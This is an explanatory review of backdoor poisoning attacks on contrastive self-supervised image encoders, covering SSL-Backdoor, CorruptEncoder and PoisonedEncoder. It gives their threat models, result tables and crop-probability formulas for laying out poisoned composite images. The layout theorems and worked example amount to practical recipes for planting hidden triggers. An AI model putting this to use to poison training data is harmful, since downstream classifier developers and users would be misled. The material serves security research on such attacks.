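# Trigger-patch poisoning of one image category in contrastive self-supervised pretraining

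## How contrastive pretraining works and what the attacker controls

A backdoored image classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain mark appears. An attacker can plant the backdoor before the classifier exists. Many classifiers are built on an encoder, a network that turns an image into a feature vector (a list of numbers), and developers pretrain encoders on large collections of unlabeled pictures, often scraped from the web. An attacker who adds altered pictures to the collection can make the encoder associate a small visible square, the trigger patch, with one category of image, such as Rottweilers. A classifier that somebody else later builds on that encoder tends to label any image containing the square a Rottweiler.

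*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated this kind of poisoning on encoders trained on images alone, in an attack now called SSL-Backdoor. Two later attacks compose the altered images differently: CorruptEncoder, from *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), and Noisy Alignment, from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025). All three exploit how contrastive learning, the usual pretraining method in this literature, handles a single image.

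### Two views of one picture

Contrastive pretraining needs no labels because its training task comes from the images. The training program makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image. It adjusts the encoder so that these two views, called a positive pair, get similar feature vectors, while other images get different ones.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the easiest method to follow. To make the first view of an image, the program cuts out a rectangle at a random position, covering 8% to 100% of the image's area. It stretches the rectangle to 224 by 224 pixels and flips it left to right half the time. It then randomly shifts the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, removes all color from one view in five, and blurs half of the views. It makes the second view the same way,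 with new random choices. From one photograph of a dog, the program might make a grey close-up of an ear and a greenish picture of the whole animal on a lawn.

Each view passes through the encoder, typically a ResNet (a standard convolutional network), which outputs a feature vector *h*. A small second network, the projection head, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z*, and the loss applies to *z*. After training, the developer throws the projection head away and keeps the encoder.

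### The loss, and where the other images come from

For one view, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the projected vector of the view, and $z_i^{+}$ is that of its partner, the other view of the same image. The negatives $\mathcal{N}_i$ are views of other images, and $z_k$ is the projected vector of one of them. The function sim is cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a smaller value makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. Training averages the loss over the views in a batch and changes the network's weights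 to lower it.

The fraction behaves like the probability of picking the true partner from a set that also contains all the negatives. For example, in a batch of two images (four views) with $\tau$ at 0.5, a view that has similarity 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with each view of the other image gives a fraction of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. Raising the similarity with the partner to 1 lowers the loss to 0.34. Keeping that similarity at 0.8 and reducing the similarity with each of the two negatives to −0.2 lowers the loss to 0.24.

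The formula doesn't refer to image categories such as dogs or cars, so any feature that the two views share and the negatives lack will lower the loss, whether it is the shape of a muzzle or a colored square that someone pasted on.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, use this formula for both SimCLR and MoCo v2, since the two methods differ mainly in how they fill $\mathcal{N}_i$. SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch. A batch of *N* images gives 2*N* views, so each positive pair has 2(*N* − 1) negatives, or 16,382 in a batch of 8,192 images. More negatives help, but batches of that size require specialized hardware.

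MoCo, which He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, proposed, keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches and uses those as negatives. The number of negatives then no longer depends on the batch size. The difficulty is that the encoder changes during training, so old vectors in the queue would soon stop being comparable with new ones. MoCo deals with this by computing the queued vectors with a second encoder that trails the first. After each training step the second encoder's weights $\theta_k$ move slightly toward the main encoder's weights $\theta_q$:

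$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1 - m)\,\theta_q$$

With the default *m* of 0.999, each step covers a thousandth of the distance. Only the main encoder learns from the loss directly.

MoCo v2 uses the same scheme but adds SimCLR's projection head and blur. In *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained it for 200 passes over ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories, with batches of 256. A linear classifier on its features reached 67.5% accuracy. SimCLR reached 61.9% at that batch size and needed batches of 8,192 to reach 66.6%. Smaller batches need less hardware, which probably explains why so many attack papers use MoCo v2. Zhang and colleagues use it by default, and Saha and colleagues could train a small MoCo v2 encoder in about twelve hours on two consumer graphics cards.

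BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), uses no negatives. It trains a network to predict, from one view, what a slowly averaged copy of that network outputs for the other view. SimSiam, introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), drops the averaged copy and only blocks the training signal from flowing back through the side that serves as the target. MSF (mean shift) extends BYOL by pulling a view toward its partner's nearest neighbors among other images as well as toward the partner.

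### Why cropping matters most

Chen and colleagues tried SimCLR's alterations singly and in pairs. No single alteration gave good features, and cropping with color distortion stood out among the pairs. Cropping may put a dog's ear in one view and the whole dog in the other, or the head in one and the hind legs in the other, so the encoder has to learn something about how dogs look to match them. Color distortion keeps the encoder from matching the views by color alone, which it could otherwise do because two crops of one photograph tend to have much the same mix of colors.

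Zhang and colleagues measured how much cropping and the other alterations each contribute, using MoCo v2 encoders pretrained on 100 ImageNet categories and tested on 100 others. Accuracy with a clean encoder was 60.8% when all the alterations were used, 44.2% with cropping alone, and 32.4% with everything except cropping. These differences are large, though they come from one method and one small encoder.

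How well an encoder learns from crops alone depends on the method. In Grill and colleagues' experiments on full ImageNet, removing every augmentation except cropping lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 67.9% to 40.3%, but BYOL's only from 72.5% to 59.4%.

Cropping also determines which parts of a picture each view contains. Blurring and recoloring leave the trigger patch in both views, but a crop can cut it out of one and magnify it in the other. A patch 50 pixels wide covers 5% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. SimCLR's smallest square crop is about 63 pixels wide, and if it contains the whole patch, the patch fills about 60% of the view. The attacker can't control where the crops fall, but can change the odds of what they contain by choosing where to place things in the picture. CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment both start by calculating those odds.

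### From features to predictions

An encoder outputs a vector of numbers called features, so a developer who wants category predictions usually freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier, the linear probe, on the feature vectors of some labeled images. The probe has one set of weights per category. It multiplies an image's features by each set, adds up the results, and picks the category with the highest total. Researchers use the probe's accuracy as their standard measure of encoder quality.

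Most experiments on trigger-patch poisoning use ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has about 127,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. Zhang and colleagues instead drew two sets of 100 categories of their own. Saha and colleagues trained their probes on 1% or 10% of the labeled training images, roughly 13 or 130 per category. On a clean MoCo v2 encoder, the probe classified 49.9% of validation images correctly when trained on 1% of the labeled images and 62.2% when trained on 10%. Both figures are low by the standards of full ImageNet training, partly because the encoder is a ResNet-18, a small model that the researchers chose so that they could do many runs.

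The probe in these experiments is trained on correctly labeled images. Saha and colleagues made sure that none of these were among the poisoned images, so the probe is not exposed to the trigger patch before the test. The backdoor still works because the probe relies entirely on the encoder's features. If the encoder places a patched photograph of a teapot among the Rottweilers, the Rottweiler weights give the highest total and the probe classifies the teapot as a Rottweiler.

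### The attacker's position

The attacker can only post pictures where a scraper will find them. Saha and colleagues assume the attacker has no control over training and doesn't know the encoder's architecture, optimizer or settings, and the same assumptions apply to the two later attacks. The attacker chooses the target category and the patch, makes the poisoned images, and decides how many to release.

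The attack depends on nobody inspecting the training images closely, which is a reasonable assumption. Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained one MoCo encoder on 940 million public Instagram pictures, gathered through about 1,500 hashtags. Saha and colleagues point out that checking a collection of that size by eye would take about as much work as labeling it, and that pretraining without labels is meant to avoid that work.

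A successful attack has to meet two goals, which Zhang and colleagues call effectiveness and utility. Effectiveness means that patched images are classified as the target category, and utility means that images without the patch are classified as accurately as they would be with a clean encoder. If accuracy on unpatched images were poor, a developer would notice and discard the encoder.

In BadNets, the classic supervised backdoor attack, the attacker pastes the patch on pictures of, for example, cats and labels them "Rottweiler". These false labels train the network to rely on the patch over anything else in the picture. Contrastive pretraining uses unlabeled pictures, so the attacker has no labels to falsify. Its only supervision is that two views came from the same picture, so the attacker has to put both the patch and something of the target category into one picture and rely on training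 to connect them.

Dai and colleagues regard the loss of labels as the main reason backdoors are harder to plant in contrastive learning. Saha and colleagues consider backdoors more practical there because nobody inspects the data. The two judgments are compatible because the first is about whether the poison works once it is in the training set, and the second is about whether it gets in.

The attacker also differs from a dishonest supplier who trains or modifies the encoder. Such a supplier can write the backdoor into the training objective by rewarding the encoder for giving patched images the features of the target category. Chen and colleagues treat such attacks as an upper bound on what poisoned data alone could achieve.

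The experiments give the attacker better access to pictures than the threat model suggests. The attacker needs pictures of the target category, though the required number has fallen from about 650 in SSL-Backdoor to three in CorruptEncoder. Saha and colleagues poisoned images in the same ImageNet-100 training set from which the probe later drew its labeled examples, and Zhang and colleagues took their three reference images from the test set of the task under attack. In both cases the attacker in effect knows what the victim will classify and has samples from the same source. A real attacker could guess that someone will want to recognize dogs, but would probably have less well-matched pictures. Dai and colleagues list the need to know the later task among the restrictive assumptions they found in existing attacks.

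### Measuring the attack

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images as a share of the whole pretraining set. The usual rate is 0.5%, or about 650 images in ImageNet-100. Because ImageNet-100 has 100 categories of roughly equal size, this is about half of the target category's images. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, poisoning every image in one category gives a rate of only 0.1%. Reports of attacks that alter the category's own images should therefore give the share of the category poisoned as well as the rate.

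The attack success rate is the share of patched images from other categories that the classifier assigns to the target category. Saha and colleagues reported counts instead. They pasted the patch on all the validation images of ImageNet-100 and counted false positives, meaning images from other categories that the classifier put in the target category. The conversion is simple. Each category has 50 validation images, so 99 × 50 = 4,950 of the 5,000 lie outside the target category, and

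$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{4{,}950} \times 100\%$$

For MoCo v2, with a poisoning rate of 0.5% and a probe trained on 1% of the labels, Saha and colleagues counted an average of 461 false positives over ten pairs of category and patch, a success rate of 9.3%. A clean encoder produces about 23 false positives on the same patched images, a baseline rate of 0.5%.

Zhang and colleagues converted these counts to a success rate of under 10%. That is correct for this MoCo v2 figure but understates the attack's success against other methods. The same experiments produced 1,442 false positives for BYOL and 830 for MSF, or success rates of 29% and 17%.

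Papers define the success rate slightly differently. Zhang and colleagues measure it over all patched test images, including those that already belong to the target category. Including these images changes the rate by at most one percentage point with 100 equal categories, but with ten the difference could reach ten points, enough to make a clean encoder look slightly backdoored.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without the patch. In Saha and colleagues' MoCo v2 runs, it was 49.9% for the clean encoder and 50.1% for the poisoned one, so poisoning barely changed it.

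Accuracy on patched images is a poor substitute for the attack's success rate. The patch hides part of the picture, which lowers accuracy somewhat even with a clean encoder. In the same runs, accuracy on patched images was 47.0% with the clean encoder and 42.5% with the poisoned one. The 4.5-point difference corresponds to about 225 images, but the target category gained almost 440 false positives. Many of the images that the backdoor moved into that category were therefore probably misclassified with the clean encoder too.

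Zhang and colleagues use CA for the clean accuracy of a clean encoder and BA, "backdoored accuracy", for the clean accuracy of a poisoned one. In the results for Noisy Alignment, however, BA appears to mean accuracy on patched images. A high BA in the first sense means the attack is well hidden, but in the second sense it means most patched images still get their correct label, so the attack has largely failed.

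## First position: paste the patch on images of the target category

SSL-Backdoor takes very little work. The attacker collects photographs of the target category, pastes the same small square on each one and puts them online. Saha and colleagues reused ten squares, numbered 10 to 19, from their earlier attack on supervised classifiers. A program made each square by generating a 4 by 4 grid of random colors and enlarging it to 50 by 50 pixels, blending neighboring colors, so the patch looks like a blurred quilt.

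In the main experiment, they pasted the patch on half the training images of one ImageNet-100 category, about 650 pictures, and left the other half unchanged. They placed the patch at random in each picture, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate how the victim's program crops images. Apart from the patch, a poisoned image is an ordinary photograph of, for example, a Rottweiler. For the test, they also pasted the patch at random places on the validation images.

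### Why the patch should become a sign of the category

Saha and colleagues base their hypothesis on the patch's rigid appearance. Matching two views of a Rottweiler normally takes some knowledge of how dogs look, but it is much easier if both views contain the patch, because the pattern changes only in size, color and sharpness. Detecting the patch also separates these views from most of the negatives. MoCo v2 compares each view with 65,536 vectors in its queue, and at a poisoning rate of 0.5% only about 330 of those come from poisoned images. The encoder can therefore greatly lower the loss on a poisoned image by detecting the patch, whatever the dog looks like.

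The hypothesis also assumes that the patch appears only with the target category. The attacker can count on this because other people's pictures are unlikely to contain that grid of random colors. Saha and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns the patch as part of the category's context, much as it might learn that saddles go with horses. The patch looks the same on a test image as it did in training, so it outweighs the rest of the picture.

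The step from detecting the patch to associating it with dogs needs the most support. An encoder could record the patch in a part of the feature vector unrelated to dogs, and a probe trained only on unpatched images would then have no particular tendency to label patched ones Rottweilers. Saha and colleagues originally thought the association formed when one view contained the patch and the other didn't, but they dropped this explanation after the attack almost failed with the patch confined to one view. Tejankar and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SSL-Backdoor, still called the association a hypothesis in 2023.

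Plots of the features give some evidence for the association. Saha and colleagues took 500 unpatched validation images from ten categories and 50 patched ones, and plotted their features with t-SNE, a method that maps long vectors to points in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbors together. The patched images clustered near the target category when the encoder was poisoned, but were scattered among all ten categories when it was clean. The BYOL plot is for gas mask, the target on which the attack worked best against BYOL, so it probably shows a tidier cluster than a typical run would.

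An encoder can also detect the patch without associating it with the target category. Dai and colleagues found that patched images cluster together regardless of their content, even under attacks that seldom move them into the target category. When they re-ran SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, its success rate was near chance.

Changjiang Li and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis from a different attack in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2023). They suspect that contrastive training creates the vulnerability by making the encoder's features stay constant across views. Their trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, so if they are right, the weakness isn't limited to colored squares.

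### Ten pairs of category and patch

Saha and colleagues ran the attack on ten target categories, each with its own patch. With a probe trained on 1% of the labels, the success rate averaged 9.3% for MoCo v2, 29.1% for BYOL and 16.8% for MSF. Clean encoders put only 30, 32 and 17 of the 4,950 patched images from other categories in the target category, or 0.3% to 0.6%. (The paper prints clean averages of 13 to 23, but these cover only the first five pairs.)

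These averages are well below what an attacker would want, but poisoning raised the number of false positives in 29 of the 30 combinations of method and pair. The exception was MSF with Rottweiler as the target, where a clean encoder produced 15 false positives and a poisoned one 14. Poisoning didn't lower clean accuracy. With BYOL, it was 60.0% for the clean encoder and averaged 61.6% for the poisoned ones. With MSF, the figures were 59.0% and 60.1%.

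Saha and colleagues also trained probes on 10% of the labels, using the same encoders. Average false positives rose to 606 (12.2%) for MoCo v2, 1,872 (37.8%) for BYOL and 1,491 (30.1%) for MSF. The table below shows their results for each pair as success rates in percent, with the share of labels used for the probe in the column headings.

| Target category (patch) | MoCo v2, 1% | MoCo v2, 10% | BYOL, 1% | BYOL, 10% | MSF, 1% | MSF, 10% |
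|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler (10) | 9.3 | 26.5 | 19.5 | 39.9 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| Tabby cat (11) | 29.9 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 50.8 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Ambulance (12) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 50.9 | 58.7 |
| Pickup truck (13) | 1.9 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Laptop (14) | 10.6 | 14.8 | 36.8 | 71.2 | 26.7 | 41.7 |
| Goose (15) | 7.1 | 11.0 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 12.3 | 68.3 |
| Pirate ship (16) | 9.4 | 11.9 | 21.1 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 20.1 |
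| Gas mask (17) | 4.7 | 5.2 | 74.4 | 86.3 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Vacuum cleaner (18) | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 47.8 |
| American lobster (19) | 13.2 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 24.5 | 2.1 | 18.6 |
| Average | 9.3 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 37.8 | 16.8 | 30.1 |

The results vary widely between target categories. With the 1% probe, MoCo v2 produced 96 false positives for pickup truck and 1,480 for tabby cat. Tabby cat accounts for about a third of MoCo v2's false positives, and without it the average success rate falls to 7.0%.

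It's hard to say why one pair of patch and category works better than another. Patch 11 appeared only with tabby cats and patch 13 only with pickup trucks, so the high rate for tabby cat could come from the category, the patch or the combination. Separating these would take runs that try several patches on one category and one patch on several categories. There is also only one result for each pair and method, so there is no way to tell how much the rate would change if the same encoder were trained again.

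Some categories or patches being easier to attack can't explain the results alone, because the best category-patch pair differs between methods. With the 1% probe, the attack worked best on tabby cat for MoCo v2, gas mask for BYOL and ambulance for MSF. It almost completely failed on tabby cat with MSF and on ambulance with MoCo v2. Pickup truck did poorly with all three methods.

The backdoor got stronger with more probe labels in 23 of the 30 combinations. The largest change was for goose with MSF, from 12.3% to 68.3% with the same encoder. The likely reason is that 13 labeled pictures show only roughly where a category lies among the features. With 130, the probe locates the category better and so responds more strongly to patched images that the encoder has placed nearby. A developer who buys more labels to improve a classifier would therefore, on average, also make it more exploitable.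 The effect may level off quickly. In the first version of their paper, Saha and colleagues attacked five of the same pairs with MoCo v2 and trained the probe on all the labels, averaging 571 false positives. The same five pairs average 359 with 1% of the labels and 585 with 10%, though these seem to be separate training runs.

### Encoders trained without matching views

If matching two views creates the association, training methods that don't match views should be much harder to attack. Saha and colleagues tested three such methods on the same poisoned images. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of a picture in order, RotNet trains it to recognize how far a picture is rotated, and MAE (masked autoencoder) trains it to fill in hidden parts. With 1% of the labels, poisoned Jigsaw encoders averaged 58 false positives, compared with 61 for clean ones, and poisoned RotNet encoders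 averaged 63, compared with 52. For MAE, false positives rose from 15 with clean encoders to 82 with poisoned ones, a success rate of 1.7%.

Factors other than views may explain part of this difference. Jigsaw and RotNet learn poor features, and with 1% of the labels their probes classified only about 20% of unpatched images correctly. An encoder that hardly recognizes a Rottweiler can form only a weak association between the patch and the breed. But with 10% of the labels their accuracy rose to 36% and 40%, and poisoning still added no false positives, so poor features are a less likely explanation. MAE had the best accuracy of all six methods, 64%, but Saha and colleagues retrained its whole network on the labeled images instead of freezing the encoder. They acknowledge that this may have erased some of the backdoor.

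With 10% of the labels, poisoning cut RotNet's accuracy on patched images from 34.6% to 26.6%, but its clean accuracy held steady and it didn't assign more patched images to the target category. RotNet is trained to predict how far an image has been rotated. The attacker always pastes the patch upright, so the patch's orientation reveals the rotation, and the encoder probably learned to detect the patch. If so, it still didn't associate the patch with the target category, the only category the patch appeared with. That supports the idea that the association comes from matching views and not just from the patch and the category occurring together.

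Supervised training can also teach a model to associate the patch with the target category. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary supervised classifiers on SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images, with correct labels, and the attack had a success rate of 24.8% on ImageNet-100. On the same data, its success rate against their contrastive encoders was between 33.9% and 70.2%, much higher than Saha and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories, the rate was 80.9% for supervised training and at most 69.2% for contrastive training. So contrastive learning is not always more vulnerable than supervised learning, even to an attack designed for it.

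### The same patches on random images

Saha and colleagues tested the patch without a target category by pasting it on a random 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images, about 6,500 pictures. They did this with five of the patches, using MoCo v2 and the 1% probe. Average accuracy on patched images was 46.6% for the clean encoder and 41.7% for the poisoned ones. Accuracy on unpatched images fell by less than one point.

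In the targeted runs, a tenth as many poisoned images had caused a 4.5-point drop. Poisoned images therefore do far more damage when they all show the same category. Saha and colleagues' explanation is that a patch that appears with many categories doesn't become strongly associated with any of them, as the hypothesis predicts.

The average again hides large differences. Accuracy fell by 16 points with patch 10 and not at all with patch 12. No category was involved, so either the patches differ or the runs vary a great deal. The targeted MoCo v2 runs suggest that the patches differ, since accuracy on patched images fell by 11 points when patch 10 was paired with Rottweilers and by less than one when patch 12 was paired with ambulances. Some of the spread among the ten pairs therefore probably comes from the patches. But a patch's effectiveness can't be a fixed property, because with MSF,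 patch 12 worked very well and patch 10 hardly worked at all.

The 16-point loss also counts a little against the view that a patch without a category is mostly harmless. The loss would make sense if the encoder had learned to detect patch 10 and grouped patched images by the patch, at the expense of their contents. Saha and colleagues don't report which categories the probe assigned to the misclassified images, so it's unclear whether it chose one or two categories or many.

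### Dogs and cats in the full ImageNet

The full ImageNet has ten times as many categories as ImageNet-100, including many breeds of dog. Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler picture in it, 0.1% of the dataset, and trained a MoCo v2 encoder on the result. A probe trained on 1% of the labels mislabeled 1,013 patched images as Rottweilers with the poisoned encoder and 52 with a clean one. Clean accuracy was 29.7% with the poisoned encoder and 30.0% with the clean one.

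The attack succeeded on 1,013 of the 49,950 patched images from other categories. That is more than twice the 458 successes that the same category and patch produced on ImageNet-100, but the full validation set is ten times larger. The success rate was only 2.0%, compared with 9.3% on ImageNet-100, even though all the Rottweiler pictures were poisoned instead of half.

The success rate misses much of the patch's effect. The five categories with the most false positives were all dogs: Rottweiler, Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke and EntleBucher. Accuracy on patched images was 5.6 points lower than with the clean encoder, a difference of 2,800 images. At most 1,013 of those can have been classified as Rottweiler, so at least about 1,800 were classified as something else, and many of them probably as other breeds.

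This makes sense because the encoder was trained without labels and Rottweilers look a lot like Dobermans, so the patch becomes associated with a region of the feature space that contains both breeds. The probe learns the boundary between them later, from only about 13 labeled pictures of each. An attacker who needs one exact breed will often get a similar one instead, but the success rate will be higher than 2.0% if the attacker only needs the classifier to report some kind of dog.

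Saha and colleagues tested this by targeting cats in general. They chose ten categories, from Persian and Siamese cats to tigers, lynxes and jaguars, and poisoned a tenth of the images in each, which kept the overall poisoning rate at 0.1%. On patched images, Egyptian cat had 1,538 false positives, tabby cat 608 and tiger cat 561, together about 5% of the validation set. These counts should be discounted somewhat, because the three categories are easy to confuse with each other and there is no count from a clean encoder for comparison. Five of the ten categories with the most false positives weren't cats.

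Even so, the three largest were all domestic cats, although half of the ten poisoned categories were wild cats. The model seems to have linked the patch to the part of the group where several categories look most alike. An attacker who spreads the poison this way needs about 1,300 pictures, as in the Rottweiler attack, but only about 130 from each category.

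## Second position: put the object and the patch in separate parts of a composite

SSL-Backdoor pastes the patch on top of the category image, so a crop that contains the patch usually contains part of the object as well. In a second group of attacks, the attacker builds a composite image with an object from the target category in one region and the patch in another. The attacker hopes that one random crop will contain only the object and the other only the patch, so that training pushes the model to give the two crops similar features.

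### PoisonedEncoder: two pictures in one frame

The first attack to join pictures in this way, *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022), didn't use a patch. Its goal is to make a classifier misclassify particular test images that the attacker picks in advance and leaves unaltered. In the paper's example, the attacker wants a traffic-sign classifier to label one photograph of a stop sign "50 mi/h", and has some pictures of 50 mi/h signs as reference images.

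Liu and colleagues state the problem as two nested optimizations. The victim solves the inner one by training an encoder on the clean and poisoned images to minimize the contrastive loss. The attacker solves the outer one by choosing poisoned images so that the resulting encoder gives the stop-sign photograph and the reference images similar features, measured by their average cosine similarity. An exact solution would require training a new encoder for every set of poisoned images the attacker tried.

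As a shortcut, Liu and colleagues join the chosen photograph and a reference image into a single picture, side by side or one above the other, in either order. When one crop falls on each half, ordinary contrastive training raises the similarity between them, as the attacker wants. Such pictures needn't look suspicious, because people already publish many like them. Liu and colleagues found examples through a Google search.

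The experiments used SimCLR encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 1% and 50 reference images. Over ten trials per task, the classifier gave the chosen image the attacker's label 80% of the time on STL-10 (everyday objects), 90% on Facemask (faces with and without masks) and 50% on EuroSAT (satellite pictures). Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points on STL-10, 1.0 on Facemask and 1.8 on EuroSAT. These success rates were measured on a few chosen images, so they can't be compared with the rates for patched images.

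### Three objections to pasted patches

CorruptEncoder, which Liu, Jia and Gong also worked on, applies the same idea to a trigger patch. Zhang and colleagues developed it because they saw three faults in SSL-Backdoor.

The main argument for separating the object and the patch is that two crops of a patched Rottweiler photograph will usually both show some of the dog. The encoder can match them by recognizing the dog and ignoring the patch, so training does little to connect the patch with the dog. This is nearly the reverse of Saha and colleagues' account, in which the attack works because the patch appears in both views.

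SSL-Backdoor also places the patch at random, so the attacker cannot control its distance from the animal. In a close-up of a dog's face, no crop of a useful size can contain the patch without the dog.

The third fault is that the attacker needs many pictures of the target category. When Zhang and colleagues re-created the attack for datasets of pets and flowers, the test sets didn't contain enough such pictures, so they had to use the same ones several times.

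### How CorruptEncoder builds a composite

The attacker starts with three reference images and traces the outline of the object in each by hand. This gives three reference objects, such as three dogs without the lawns or sofas behind them. The attacker also collects background images, which can show anything. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from Places365, a large collection of photographs of scenes.

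For each composite, a program picks one object and one background photograph at random. It leaves the object at its original size and cuts a randomly placed rectangle from the background, enlarging the photograph first if it is too small. The rectangle is as tall as the object and about twice as wide if the object and patch go side by side, or as wide and about twice as tall if one goes above the other. The program pastes the object against the left, right, top or bottom edge of the rectangle and the patch in the middle of the remaining area.

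With 650 composites and three objects, each dog appears about 217 times, in front of many different scenes. Only the dog and the patch recur together.

Cutting out the object takes manual work, but it makes a large difference. A whole reference image includes scenery, and a crop that lands on the scenery pairs the patch with grass or carpet instead of the dog. Zhang and colleagues compared the two options on four target categories, using the same MoCo v2 setup:

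| Target category | Success rate with the whole reference image (%) | Success rate with the cut-out object (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 7.3 | 90.6 | 83.3 |
| Ski mask | 37.6 | 84.3 | 46.7 |
| African hunting dog | 53.2 | 89.9 | 36.7 |
| Shih-Tzu | 72.7 | 86.7 | 14.0 |
| Average | 42.7 | 87.9 | 45.2 |

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the category. For Rottweilers, the attack barely worked without the cut-out, while for Shih-Tzus, the whole image worked nearly as well as the cut-out. With only three reference images per category, one unlucky choice of photograph could explain much of that variation.

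### The odds that the two crops fall as intended

The attacker must still choose the size of the background, the position of the object and the position of the patch. Zhang and colleagues choose them by calculating how often two random crops will capture the object and the patch separately.

Let the background be $b_w$ pixels wide and $b_h$ high. The object fits in a rectangle $o_w$ by $o_h$, and the patch is a square of side $l$. Zhang and colleagues treat each crop as a square of side $s$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere in the picture. Its top left corner can then fall anywhere in an area of $(b_w - s)(b_h - s)$.

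The first probability, $p_1(s)$, is the chance that a crop lies entirely inside the object's rectangle:

$$p_1(s) = \frac{(o_w - s)(o_h - s)}{(b_w - s)(b_h - s)}$$

The second, $p_2(s)$, is the chance that a crop contains the whole patch and doesn't touch the object's rectangle:

$$p_2(s) = \frac{d_w(s)\,d_h(s)}{(b_w - s)(b_h - s)}$$

Here $d_w(s)$ and $d_h(s)$ are the distances that the crop can slide horizontally and vertically and still meet both conditions. If the object and patch are side by side in the best positions, $d_w(s)$ is the smaller of $s - l$ and $b_w - o_w - s$, and $d_h(s)$ is the smaller of $s - l$ and $b_h - s$. The first limit applies to small crops, which lose the patch if they slide too far, and the second applies to large crops, which would overlap the object or cross the edge of the picture. Both probabilities are zero for crops too large to fit, and $p_2$ is also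 zero for crops smaller than the patch.

The total probability averages the product over all crop sizes up to the shorter side of the background, $S = \min(b_w, b_h)$:

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

The attacker wants $p$ to be as large as possible. Two theorems settle most of the layout.

According to Theorem 1, the object in a side-by-side layout should touch the outer edge of the background, and the patch should sit at the center of the area that the object leaves free. If there were a gap between the object and the outer edge, a crop containing the patch couldn't reach it without crossing the object. Moving the object to the edge adds that space to the patch's side. Centering the patch there gives a crop as much room as possible to shift in every direction. Placing the patch right next to the object would be the worst choice, since almost any crop that contained the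 patch would also include part of the object.

By Theorem 2, the background should be exactly as tall as the object whenever it is wider than the object. A taller background would give crops around the patch more vertical room, but it would also add many useless crop positions above or below the object. These positions lower both probabilities, so the loss always outweighs the gain.

Neither theorem gives the best width for the background. A wider background leaves more room for crops that contain the patch and miss the object, but it also lowers the chance that the other crop lands inside the object. The best width depends on the sizes of the object and patch, and it has no simple expression because the formulas change form at several crop sizes. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated $p$ for a range of widths and found that it peaks when the background is about twice as wide as the object.

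An earlier version of their paper derives the same dimensions from a rougher argument. If the object fills a share $\alpha$ of the picture, the chance that exactly one of two crops lands on it is roughly $2\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, which is highest when $\alpha$ is one half. That version places the patch at random within the central part of the free area and reports the same main success rates as the later one. The theorems therefore seem to justify a design that had already worked in experiments.

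### A worked example

Suppose the object is 150 by 150 pixels, the patch is 40 by 40 and the background is 300 by 150. The object fills the left half, and the patch sits in the center of the right half, 55 pixels from each edge of that half.

For a crop 100 pixels wide, the corner can take any of 200 horizontal and 50 vertical positions. A crop inside the object has 50 horizontal positions and all 50 vertical ones, so

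$$p_1(100) = \frac{50 \times 50}{200 \times 50} = 0.25$$

A crop around the patch can start anywhere from the middle of the picture to 50 pixels right of it, because a crop that started further right would run off the edge. That again leaves 50 by 50 positions, so $p_2(100)$ is also 0.25. The chance that one crop contains the object and the other contains the patch is therefore $0.25 \times 0.25$, or 6.25%.

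Other crop sizes do worse, apart from those slightly smaller than 100 pixels:

| Crop side (pixels) | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.375 | 0.019 | 0.7% |
| 80 | 0.318 | 0.104 | 3.3% |
| 95 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 6.3% |
| 120 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 2.8% |
| 140 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.4% |

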